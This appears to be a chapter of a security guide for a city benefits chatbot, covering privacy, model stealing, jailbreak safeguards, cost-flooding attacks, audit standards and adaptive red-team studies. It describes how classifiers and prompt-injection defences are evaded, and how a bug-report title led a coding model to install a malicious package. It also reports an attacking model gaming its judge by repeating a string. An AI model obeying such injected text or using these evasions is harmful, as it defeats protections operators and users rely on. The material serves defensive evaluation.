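Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a model can reveal about any single training record. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in one record, such as one resident's file. Let M be a training method that involves chance, so that M(D) is the model it happens to produce from D, and let S be any set of possible models. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

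Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In words, adding or removing one resident's file hardly changes the probability of any outcome. For example, S could be the set of all models that complete the sentence "Ms Novak's monthly income is" with the correct figure. Suppose a model trained without her file has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing that figure. With her file included and ε = 1, the probability is at most 2.7 in a million, plus δ. With ε = 8, it could be up to about 3,000 in a million (0.3%), plus δ. The protection is therefore strong when ε is small and weakens to very little as ε grows.

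δ is an additional probability that the limit does not cover, and it has to be tiny. Imagine a "training method" that simply publishes one complete file, chosen at random from 50,000. It satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/50,000, although it always exposes somebody. The city would want a δ far below that, perhaps one in ten million. It would also have to count residents rather than documents, because the protection weakens if one person has twenty letters in the training data.

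To train a model this way, software limits how much each record can change it and adds random noise to the changes. This makes training more expensive and the model less accurate, especially about facts that appear in only a few records, because the noise is meant to hide them.

An operator that buys in its model can rarely use differential privacy, because it can only be applied during training. With a hosted model, according to OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, the supplier operates the model and the customer secures the application around it, so the city has no say in the training algorithm. If the city fine-tunes a rented model, it can use differential privacy only if the provider offers it. If it fine-tunes an open model on its own machines, it can apply the method itself, but the guarantee covers only the records it adds, not the original training data.

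Differential privacy also does not protect a record that the service fetches while answering, because the model reads that record in its context and can repeat all of it. It is cheaper and safer not to train on the city's 50,000 case files at all.

### Copying the model

When someone copies a model, the loss falls on the company that trained it. One method is to calculate part of the model's internal numbers, its parameters, from its responses. The probabilities for the next token come from scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. The model computes these tens of thousands of scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers h by multiplying h by a fixed table of parameters W, the last layer:

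scores = W · h

*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains why this reveals information about the model's last layer. If h has 2,048 entries, the lists of scores can vary in only 2,048 independent directions, however long they are. Someone who collects enough lists can count the directions and then calculate W, apart from a choice of coordinates.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did this with two OpenAI models for less than $20, and found that h had 1,024 entries in ada and 2,048 in babbage. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered the exact length of h and estimated that extracting the whole table would cost less than $2,000 in queries. This was the first attack to obtain precise parameters from a commercial model, but it yielded only one layer. Providers can make the attack much harder by withholding the scores or making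 them less precise. The city's chat page shows only finished text, so visitors cannot collect the scores.

The other method, distillation, needs only the answers. Someone asks a strong model many questions and trains a weaker one on the replies. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of doing it to Claude without permission. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax, made through a total of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to the new model within 24 hours.

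Fortune (2026) reported these claims as allegations, and none of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published its account. Anthropic says it identified the companies through technical traces such as network addresses and request data, which outsiders can't check. Anthropic also uses the case to argue for export controls on chips, so it has an interest in how people interpret the case. The method it describes is plausible regardless of who used it.

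Copying is hard to stop because it can be spread over many accounts. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts come to fewer than 700 each, which a busy programmer could reach in normal work, so a limit per account would hardly have helped. Anthropic instead looks for many accounts that send similar requests about the same narrow skill, shares what it finds with other companies and checks new accounts more strictly. These measures can slow copiers down and sometimes expose them, but copiers can still train on any answer good enough to help a customer.

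The city's assistant is a poor target for this. At 100,000 messages a month, its total traffic would take more than 13 years to reach 16 million. A rival could copy how it explains housing allowance, but that information is already public.

### What the city can put out of reach

Data can be completely protected only if they are absent from everything a visitor can influence, or if ordinary software prevents access to them. The table shows how this applies to the benefits assistant.

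| Data | Where they are | Can the city rule out extraction? |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords for connected services | Server configuration | Yes, no model receives them |
| System prompt and tool descriptions | Model context | No, so they should contain nothing harmful |
| Another resident's case file | Database, behind the login check | Yes, if the code and the login work |
| Internal guidance for caseworkers | Separate index | Yes, if the assistant cannot search it |
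| What a resident types about herself | Model context, together with partner pages | No, though removing links closes the main channel |
| Case files as training data | Nowhere, if nobody trains on them | Yes |
| Text from the provider's training data | The rented model | No, only the provider can reduce it |
| The model's parameters | The provider's servers | The provider has to protect them |
| The model's way of answering | Every answer | No |

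Absence is the stronger of the two protections, because a programming mistake can open the database to the wrong person but cannot reveal a conversation that the city deleted after thirty days. Absence is also easy to lose. A year after launch, somebody may decide that the assistant should greet residents by name and mention their open applications, and a developer may put the case file into the model's context to do this. The clause requires a new test before any change to the system prompt or the tools, and it should also require one before a model is given any new data to read.

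## Abuse: harmful requests, off-purpose use and running up costs

A visitor can misuse the benefits assistant even when no model can reach the case files. He might ask it how to forge a payslip, have it write his history essay, or run a script that sends it long messages all night. The aims of this abuse are, respectively, to get harmful content, to use a general-purpose model for free, and to damage the city's budget and service.

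A control against one kind of abuse usually misses the others. The payslip question is about benefits, so a filter that admits only questions about benefits lets it through. The essay is harmless, so a safety filter would not stop it. The script can send ten harmless questions about child benefit every second, and each would pass both filters. A limit on the number of messages would stop the script, but not someone who needs only one answer about payslips.

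### Training the model to refuse

Providers train their models to decline harmful requests, including disguised ones. OpenAI tested this training in GPT-6 Astra with the production filters switched off. The test used a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that attacker models had written to get past GPT models. Astra refused 98.2% of the prompts about severe biological risks, 94.7% of those about moderate violence and 91.5% of those about hacking.

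GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3%, 21.6% and 59.0%, but the comparison is biased in Astra's favor because OpenAI chose prompts designed to defeat older models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data, so Astra's result can't be due to familiarity alone.

GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model in the same family, refused 73.0% of the severe biological prompts and 77.0% of those about moderate violence. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's better scores may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests. As with prompt injection, choosing a cheaper model can weaken protection, and here it may also increase wrongful refusals.

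### Separate filters for questions and answers

With refusal training alone, the model that decides whether to refuse is the same one the attacker is trying to mislead. Providers therefore add classifiers, separate models that only judge whether content is harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version.

The developers first write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden content in plain language. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then writes example questions and answers for both categories, and software creates variations by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreak techniques. The developers use these examples to train an input classifier, which reads the user's message, and an output classifier, which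 reads the answer as the main model writes it. After every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if that likelihood is too high.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a field. The testers tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One report seemed to show a successful attack, but the researchers found that a software error had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the output. A city that installs its own output filter should test for the same error.

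The prototype refused far more ordinary requests than later versions. An improved version, trained to block information on chemical weapons, refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38% of everyday traffic and used 23.7% more computing power. The human testers attacked only the prototype, so their 3,000 hours of testing are weak evidence that the improved version resists jailbreaks.

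*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two ways around this pair of classifiers. An attacker can split a forbidden question into pieces scattered through harmless text, or get the model to answer in code words that look harmless to a classifier that hasn't seen the question. Such tricks also make the model less capable. One such trick cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%.

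The new system reads the question and answer together and works in two stages to save money. First, a probe checks every exchange using a very small calculation on numbers the main model already produces. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system combines both scores. The table compares this design with its predecessors. A high-risk success is a method that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

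| System | High-risk successes | Everyday requests refused | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for question and answer together | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages, with a probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

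The new system adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model, down from about 24% for the previous generation. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on it and found no method that got answers to all eight questions.

It is less clear that the probe made the system harder to defeat. If attacks succeeded as often as they did against the two-stage system without a probe, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 successes on average, and testers would find one or none almost half the time. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for that earlier system, with considerable effort and automated tools. The drop in refusals is also smaller when measured against the previous generation. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but they measured only 0.073% for the previous generation themselves.

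These classifiers detect information about weapons of mass destruction, which users of a benefits service rarely request. The city can't infer from the classifiers' performance how reliably a model will refuse to forge a payslip or write a threatening letter to a caseworker.

### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had found a universal jailbreak in every system it examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. An expert using a publicly known weakness found one in 10 minutes in one leading system. In another, released six months later, the search took over 7 hours and required a new method.

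Both attacks concerned biological misuse, which companies defend against most heavily. The institute often found jailbreaks for other harmful requests much more easily, and models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak. More capable models were hardly more resistant, with capability accounting for only about 10% of the variation in how well models withstood attacks. The effort a company puts into safeguards seems to matter more. A speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, says jailbreaking takes about 30 minutes for some providers' latest models and five hours for others.

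In 2026, experts could still find jailbreaks within hours. According to The Decoder, the institute took six hours to develop one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. The testers were helped considerably by being able to read the safety monitor's reasoning and see its decisions immediately, which real attackers can't do. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks they reported, but the institute expects to find similar ones.

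Astra did better in tests by four private companies, which found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. But OpenAI found some in its own searches and took measures against them.

The need for several hours of expert work will deter a bored visitor, but a criminal group can easily put in that time. Once somebody publishes a working method, others can copy it in minutes until the provider blocks it. Automation may also reduce the human effort. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

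Jaiswal and colleagues point out that anyone can download an open model and develop attacks offline. If the city runs such a model on its own machines, it might see only the attempt that works.

If the city rents its model, all its visitors reach the provider through the city's account, so a few people asking for help with malware could lead the provider to restrict the whole service. OpenAI lets customers attach a safety identifier to each request so that it can act against a single end user. The city should use a random code as the identifier for each user account or chat session, and keep any link between codes and names to itself. An anonymous visitor can get a new code by starting a new session, so the identifier is better at protecting the city's account than at stopping that visitor.

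### What false alarms mean for residents

Suppose 100 of the assistant's 100,000 monthly messages are malicious. The city's filter catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious messages | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Innocent messages | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

The filter flags 1,094 messages, of which only 95, or 8.7%, are malicious. Catching every malicious message would raise that share only to 9.1%, because malicious messages are so rare. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.05% of innocent messages, it would flag about 50 of them, and roughly two in three flagged messages would be malicious.

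Anthropic's classifiers achieve such a low rate partly because they detect a narrow kind of content that rarely appears in ordinary conversation. Filtering for harmful content in general is harder at a benefits office, where innocent messages often mention violence or crime ("does the money my son makes from dealing count as income?"). A general filter may also misclassify messages from residents who write in a second language.

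False alarms will therefore fall unevenly. Suppose 5,000 of the monthly messages mention violence, crime or self-harm, and half of the false alarms fall on them. The filter then wrongly flags 10% of these messages and about 0.5% of the others. The people who need help most urgently face ten times the average rate, even though the average of 1% looks tolerable.

Stronger safeguards can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. OpenAI reports tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, in which Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1%. The requests concerned biology, so the percentages don't apply to housing allowance, but a city that tightens its own filter should expect the same trade-off.

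The city can reduce false alarms by sending flagged messages to a second, more careful classifier. If this classifier confirms 95% of the malicious ones and 5% of the innocent ones, the assistant refuses about 90 malicious messages and 50 innocent ones, but about 10 malicious messages get through instead of 5. The calculation assumes that the two classifiers make independent errors. If both wrongly flag the same innocent messages about violence, the second check will be less help to the residents who wrote them.

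The wording of a refusal also matters. Jaiswal and colleagues found that some small models return nothing in response to certain prompts, and a resident who sees an empty box may think the website is broken. If she sees "I can't help with this request", she may think the office has rejected her application. The assistant should say that it can't answer this message, give the office's telephone number and add that the refusal doesn't affect her application. For that to be true, the city must keep the filter's flags out of her case file. If a message mentions self-harm, the assistant should also show a crisis line.

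The city also has to consider how much harm the missed messages can do. Someone who gets tips on forging a payslip from the assistant could probably have got them from a general-purpose chatbot, and a caseworker can still check the payslip with the employer. A fairly lenient filter therefore seems right for this service, with the provider's own safeguards covering the most dangerous content.

### Using the assistant for something else

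In December 2023, visitors to a California Chevrolet dealer's website got its sales chatbot to write computer code. One of them also got it to agree to sell him a car for one dollar. A month later, a customer who couldn't locate his parcel got the delivery company DPD's chatbot to write a poem about how useless the chatbot was. DPD switched off the part of the chatbot that wrote it. In both cases the embarrassment mattered more than the cost of the extra usage, though two widely shared incidents can't show how common such use is.

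An essay costs the city little. If the city pays $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, an essay that takes 3,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens costs about 5 cents. If 3% of the monthly messages, or 3,000, were such requests, they would cost about $156.

A topic filter that catches 90% of these requests saves the city about $140. If it also rejects 2% of the 97,000 genuine messages, or 1,940, and only one in ten of those leads to an €8 call to the office, the calls cost the city more than €1,500. A strict topic filter would therefore cost more than the misuse it prevents. Questions that are only partly about benefits ("my landlord has turned off the heating, what can I do?") would also be hard for it to classify, and a student can get around it by asking for an essay on the history of housing allowance.

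Fixed answers prevent off-purpose text more reliably. The city could write answers to the forty most common questions and let the model choose among them, so that it writes new text only when none fits. This also keeps the model from rewording the deadlines and amounts in those answers. But a service with only fixed answers would be little more than an FAQ page.

Limiting the length of answers does the least harm to genuine users. If each answer is at most 400 tokens, or roughly 300 words, a student needs at least five requests for a 1,500-word essay and has to join the pieces. The limit applies whatever the subject, so it can't reject a resident by mistake. But it can cut off an important exception at the end of an answer, so the system prompt should ask for answers well below the limit, with a link to the full rules.

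For the benefits assistant, short answers and a simple retrieval check would probably be enough. If no passage in the index is close to the question, the assistant replies with a fixed text about what it can do and how to reach the office. A question about the French Revolution would usually get this reply, and the second model call would not run. Some off-purpose requests, such as requests for poems, will still get through, but the city can tolerate a few of them.

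The city should worry more about someone who writes software that sends thousands of other people's questions through the chat, offering them a free chatbot at the city's expense. The best controls against this are limits on volume and spending.

### A flood of expensive requests

A conventional denial-of-service attack sends so many requests that a website's servers stop responding. With a rented model, the provider may instead handle every request and bill the city, which security specialists call "denial of wallet". Unbounded consumption, OWASP's entry for this risk, rose from tenth place to sixth in 2026.

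Suppose a script sends 10 requests a second for a day, or 864,000 in total. Each contains 10,000 input tokens and makes the model write 4,000 output tokens. The attacker can reach that much input by pasting in long texts or by letting a conversation grow long. At the prices above:

- **Input:** 864,000 × 10,000 tokens × $4 per million = $34,560
- **Output:** 864,000 × 4,000 tokens × $20 per million = $69,120

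The total is $103,680 for one day, or 12 cents a request. An ordinary exchange with 3,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens costs 2 cents, so the city would normally pay about $2,000 a month. The flood would use up more than four years of that budget.

The table shows how much the same flood of requests costs under different controls. Every row after the first assumes a limit of 3,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens per request.

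| Control | Requests answered in a day | Cost for the day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 864,000 | $103,680 |
| Length limits only | 864,000 | $17,280 |
| Daily quota of 30 messages per network address; attacker has 1,000 addresses | 30,000 | $600 |
| Login required, 30 messages per account; attacker has 50 accounts | 1,500 | $30 |
| Hard spending limit of $200 a day, no quota | 10,000 | $200 |

Length limits cut the cost by five sixths and hardly affect residents, whose questions are usually short. The input limit must cover the whole context, including the conversation history and the retrieved passages. Some models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and providers usually charge for it as output, so the output limit must include it too.

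OWASP recommends quotas on how many requests a single source can make in a given period, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The length of the period matters, because an attacker who wants to keep up 10 requests a second needs only 30 addresses if each is limited to 20 messages a minute, but 28,800 if each is limited to 30 messages a day. Criminals rent out networks of infected computers large enough for that, but renting one takes more effort than running a script at home.

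A daily quota per address can also block people who share an address. Everyone in a library or a homeless shelter may have the same one, and mobile operators often put many customers behind a single address. Together, these users could send the thirty allowed messages by mid-morning, and the residents affected would be among those who most need the assistant. The city could set a higher quota for addresses it knows many people share, or let visitors log in to continue once the anonymous quota is used up.

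Requiring a login from the start is the most effective of these controls against a flood of requests, because an attacker can't easily obtain thousands of resident accounts. But it would exclude people who don't have an account yet and deter those who want to ask something in confidence, such as whether leaving a violent partner affects their allowance. The city offers anonymous access for these people, so it should keep a modest anonymous quota and give larger quotas to people who log in.

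A hard spending limit caps the loss whatever the attacker does, but the service shuts down when it reaches the limit. At 2 cents a request and 10 requests a second, the flood uses up $200 in just under 17 minutes. Without length limits, it would take less than three minutes. The assistant then stays off until midnight, and the attacker can repeat this every day. The spending limit therefore helps an attacker who wants to disable the service, for example before an application deadline.

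Genuine demand can have the same effect. The $200 limit is three times the average daily cost, so if a news report about a new heating allowance quadrupled traffic, the assistant would shut down by evening, just when many people had questions.

The city can reduce the effect of the outage by giving logged-in residents a separate budget, so that a flood of anonymous requests can't use up their share. Hourly limits would let the service recover sooner after a short attack. A warning at half the limit would give an employee time to block the source or, if the traffic is genuine, raise the limit. The city should also find out whether the provider's spending limit stops requests or only sends an email, and enforce the limit on its own server if necessary.

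The order of the checks also affects the cost. The server should count messages and measure their length before it calls any model, including a paid safety classifier, or a flood of messages will run up a bill for filtering. When the budget runs out, the chat page can switch to a keyword search of the city's pages and to the forty fixed answers, neither of which needs a model.

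## How protection is verified

The city has to find out whether its design, filters and spending limits protect the assistant. An auditor can check whether the agreed controls are present, and a tester can check whether attacks fail. The clause requires both checks because the assistant can pass one and fail the other.

An auditor can confirm that every message passes through a filter without knowing how many attacks get past it. But an attack test can miss a flaw that a programmer would find in minutes by reading the code. Suppose the supplier has built the weaker case lookup, which accepts any case number and relies on the model to refuse. The clause provides for at most 8,000 attempts at one goal. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of success, a tester who makes all 8,000 has a 45% chance of seeing none succeed.

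### Requirements an auditor can check

OWASP wrote its Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS) for the first kind of check. According to OWASP, version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters. The chapters cover training data, input validation, changes to the model, infrastructure, access control, the supply chain, model behaviour and output, memory and embeddings, agents, the Model Context Protocol (a common way of connecting models to tools), adversarial robustness, and monitoring.

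Every requirement begins with "Verify that". *序文*, the preface to a working draft of the standard, explains that an outsider must be able to confirm each one objectively through testing, inspection or audit, so "the service shall be maximally protected" would not qualify.

A requirement can be checkable and still allow weak protection. One example is v1.0-C9.4.3, which OWASP uses to explain its numbering: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule". An auditor can check this in the records of the system that issues the credentials, but the requirement sets no maximum interval, so a schedule of once every ten years would pass.

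The table gives four requirements from *C11 敵対的堅牢性と攻撃耐性 (Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance)*, a chapter from a partly translated Japanese edition of the same draft. The draft had 14 chapters and the final version, 1.0, has 12, so a contract should take its wording and numbers from the final version.

| Draft requirement | Level | Evidence for the benefits assistant | What the evidence leaves open |
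|---|---|---|---|
| 11.6.1: inputs from untrusted sources "pass through anomaly detection" before the model reads them | 2 | The filter's settings; log entries for flagged partner pages; a doctored page that the auditor submits | How many other doctored pages would pass |
| 11.1.1: guardrails prevent the model from producing forbidden kinds of content | 1 | The list of forbidden content; records of refusals; a few live requests | Whether a reworded request works |
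| 11.1.2: a set of attack prompts is "run on every model update or release" | 1 | Dated results, compared with the dates of model changes | Whether the set contains any attack that a current attacker would use |
| 11.2.4: robustness tests "use adaptive attacks" designed to defeat the service's own defences | 3 | The testers' report on what they knew and how they adapted | Attacks that the testers didn't think of |

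Documents are the weakest kind of evidence. One step in an assessment by HITRUST, a security certification body, is to confirm that a policy on the subject exists, even an unwritten one. Beard works for a consultancy that sells testing, but he is right to argue in *OWASP AISVS 1.0* that governance documents alone don't prove that controls work.

Logs are better evidence because they show what a control did on an ordinary day. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends recording the model's input and output, the detection signals, the model version and any blocking, in a format that reveals later changes. The auditor could pick fifty flagged messages from one week and check what the resident saw in each case. These logs contain what people wrote about their marriages and debts, so the city should remove names before the auditor sees the logs and delete old entries.

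Under two requirements from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, a service must validate untrusted input and must block or clean any input in which it detects malicious patterns. A filter that never detects anything would meet both requirements.

### Which level, and what AISVS leaves out

OWASP assigns each AISVS requirement to one of three levels. Level 1 is a baseline for every AI system, including internal tools. Level 2 is for production systems, customer-facing AI and systems that process personal data. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure, safety-critical AI, high-value targets and regulated industries. OWASP advises most production systems to aim for at least level 2. This advice clearly suits the benefits assistant.

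"Maximal protection" therefore doesn't automatically mean level 3. Several level 3 requirements in the draft would do little for residents, although a benefits office arguably belongs to a regulated sector. One is for watermarks that identify unauthorised copies of a model, which would protect the provider. Another is for mathematical proofs of robustness for safety-critical parts where the model's architecture allows them.

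The adaptive attacks in 11.2.4 would be useful, though, and the draft requires them only at level 3. If version 1.0 keeps this rule, a supplier could meet every level 2 requirement without anyone having tried attacks designed to defeat its specific defences. The city can avoid this by requiring level 2 plus adaptive testing, as item 5 of the clause does.

AISVS also leaves out ordinary web security. Its draft preface excludes topics such as session management and SQL injection prevention, and refers readers to OWASP's older Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS). arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)* describes ASVS as a set of requirements for web applications and the interfaces between programs, and says version 5.0.0 was released in May 2025. In the benefits assistant, the server uses the login session to determine whose case file to open. The control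 that matters most to the resident's neighbour is therefore in ASVS, and a contract that names only AISVS would not require it.

Real attacks can also cross from the model into the systems around it. *The first real standard for AI security* (2026) describes how the researcher Adnan Khan showed in February 2026 that he could compromise the published versions of Cline, an AI coding tool, just by posting a bug report whose title contained an instruction. A model read the title and installed a malicious package, which tampered with the system that builds the software and reached the credentials for publishing it. Only the first step was a prompt injection, so an audit limited to the model would have missed the rest.

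### Ways of testing with attacks

For the second check, OWASP publishes an AI Testing Guide, which covers security along with other aspects of trustworthiness. Testers have four main methods, which differ in cost and in what they can find.

The cheapest check is a fixed test set of prompts that have worked against some model before. Software sends them to the service and counts how many succeed. Every supplier faces the same prompts, so a buyer can compare the results. Christoph Endres, whose start-up is working with Germany's BSI on a guide to testing language models, makes this case in CISPA's *How the Startup Sequire Technology Is Shaping Security Standards for Language Models*. But suppliers can train their models and filters on the same prompts, and a good score is then little evidence of protection against other prompts.

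In an automated attack search, a second model writes an attack, then uses the service's response to write a better one. The search can run all night for a few hundred dollars. It works best when the software can measure which failed attempts came closer to succeeding, and it may miss a route that a person would notice, such as a comment field on the advice centre's website that the indexing software copies.

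Expert testers, often called a red team, find ways around a model's protections. The UK AI Security Institute's experts found jailbreaks in heavily defended models within hours. Good testers are expensive, and two teams can reach quite different results, so a report of no successful attacks means little unless it includes who did the testing and how long they spent.

A bug bounty pays outsiders for each weakness they report. It brings in people the city would not have thought to hire, and it can continue after launch. But if nobody reports anything for three months, the assistant may be secure or the reward may be too small to interest anyone. The city should give participants a copy of the service with invented residents, so that a successful attack doesn't expose real case files.

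### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of test method matters. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had tested with fixed prompts or search methods not adapted to the defence.

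The attacks in the study were adaptive, and all repeated the same four steps: propose an attack, score the result, select the most promising attempts, and use them to improve the next proposal. In the search attack, which could use up to 800 queries per test case, a language model wrote new variants and another model rated each result from 1 to 10. In the reinforcement-learning attack, the attacking model also read the methods section of the paper describing the defence, and training adjusted its parameters according to what worked.

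Eight of the defences were tested on 80 cases from AgentDojo, which was also used to test CaMeL. The table compares AgentDojo's standard fixed attack with the search attack. Every row uses Gemini 2.5 Pro except the last, where the defence is a specially trained version of Llama 3.3.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
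| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks text so the model can tell sources apart | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Model Armor | Google's commercial filter | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 0% | 89% | 58% |
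| MetaSecAlign | Training on examples of injections | 5% | 96% | 73% |

MetaSecAlign had reported that 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the assistant completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. A filter that strict would probably exceed the clause's limit on wrongful refusals.

The other four defences did no better. An attack using reinforcement learning defeated RPO, a system prompt optimised to resist jailbreaks, in 98% of cases. It defeated both StruQ and Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, in every case tested. Data Sentinel checks whether a text distracts a model from repeating a secret word. Its developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but this attack evaded it every time and made the model perform the attacker's task about as well as an undefended model would.

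Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers every advantage, which is normal in security research but affects how a buyer should read the percentages. The search attack received each filter's confidence score, while a visitor to the city's chat sees only whether the assistant answers. They also say they were not studying how hard the defences are to break. An operator does want to know that, and their data partly show this. Where the search succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defence, which is few enough for a patient visitor to send in an evening.

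The 99% result isn't direct evidence against datamarking or encoding, because the spotlighting the researchers describe uses delimiters, the version that Hines and colleagues had already found weak. Against GPT-5 Mini with spotlighting, the search succeeded in only 47% of cases. The researchers believe a larger budget would raise this rate considerably, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

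The study also left out CaMeL and similar designs, because an attack on a plan the model has already fixed would be bound to fail in most of the test cases. The study therefore shows that defences that rely on a model recognising or ignoring an attack are weak against an attacker who adapts to them. It doesn't show that a server is weak in this way if it takes the resident's identity from the login session.

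### A contest with more than 500 participants

As part of the same study, the researchers held a public competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people competed against ten models and five of the defences. In each challenge, participants tried to make an assistant carry out a harmful action by writing a text that it would come across while working for somebody else. They could watch the assistant's reasoning and tool calls, but didn't know whether a defence was active.

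Participants beat every challenge, although most submissions failed. With spotlighting as the defence, fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, compared with 43.7% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without spotlighting, 28.8% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the defence seems to have made that model more vulnerable.

The apparent difference between the two versions is probably an illusion. They were separate challenges, and the people who tried each may have differed in skill and persistence. Some participants were experts, while others may have submitted the same text repeatedly. The success rate per submission in an open contest therefore depends as much on the participants as on the service.

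People and the search attack both tried 29 scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the participants, because many people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A city that can afford only one tester might do about as well with good software, but several people with different ideas are better than either.

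### What a success rate has to state

The city can learn almost nothing from a supplier's reported "attack success rate of 0.5%" unless it also knows the attacker's goal, knowledge and number of attempts, which version of the model was attacked, and who decided whether an attempt had worked. The study's results show how much each of these can change the figure.

The more demanding the attacker's goal, the lower the measured success rate. In the contest, an attack counted only if the assistant also completed its user's original task, a condition that doesn't apply to the study's main results. A supplier could halve its reported rate by adding a similar condition, without making the service safer.

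In tests with one model, the search attack succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and in 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. The city should assume that an attacker will eventually learn the design, since suppliers describe their products in brochures and former employees talk about them.

Results for GPT-5 Mini without any added defence show why the number of tries matters. The fixed attack never succeeded against it. The search succeeded in 75% of cases, but the median number of queries before the first success was 58, so a tester who stopped after ten would have missed most of these weaknesses. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, which gives some support to the clause's figure of 200, at least for attackers of this kind.

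The model can matter more than the defence. With Spotlighting in place, the fixed attack succeeded 1% of the time against MetaSecAlign and 28% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A city that rents Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore cannot rely on the 1% figure, even if a vendor quotes it accurately.

A report should also state the denominator of any success rate. In the contest, the same results give a success rate of 0.4% when counted per submission and 100% when counted per challenge.

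### When the judge is wrong

Somebody has to decide whether each attempt worked. With tens of thousands of attempts, testers usually give this job to a model, which makes two kinds of mistake. Let p be the true success rate, s the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate is then

measured rate = p · s + (1 − p) · f

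If attacks succeed 1% of the time, and the judge correctly labels 90% of the successes but also labels 2% of the failures as successes, the measured success rate is 2.9%, almost three times the true rate. Failures are so much more common than successes that even this small error rate produces most of the measured successes.

The judge's errors have a worse effect when testers count the series that contain at least one success. If the judge wrongly reports a success in 0.1% of failed attempts, it will report at least one in about 18% of series of 200 failed attempts. That is about 7 of 40 series, so the supplier would exceed the clause's limit of 2 even if no attack had worked. A person should therefore confirm every reported success.

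An attacking model can also learn to exploit the judge that scores its attacks. In the tests of StruQ, the model learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, although this revealed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their attacks by hand. In the contest, human judges ruled on appeals because the automatic scoring sometimes failed.

Successful attacks that the judge misses are harder to notice, since nobody looks at attempts marked as failures. The tester should have a person read a random sample of those attempts, especially in languages the judge handles less well.

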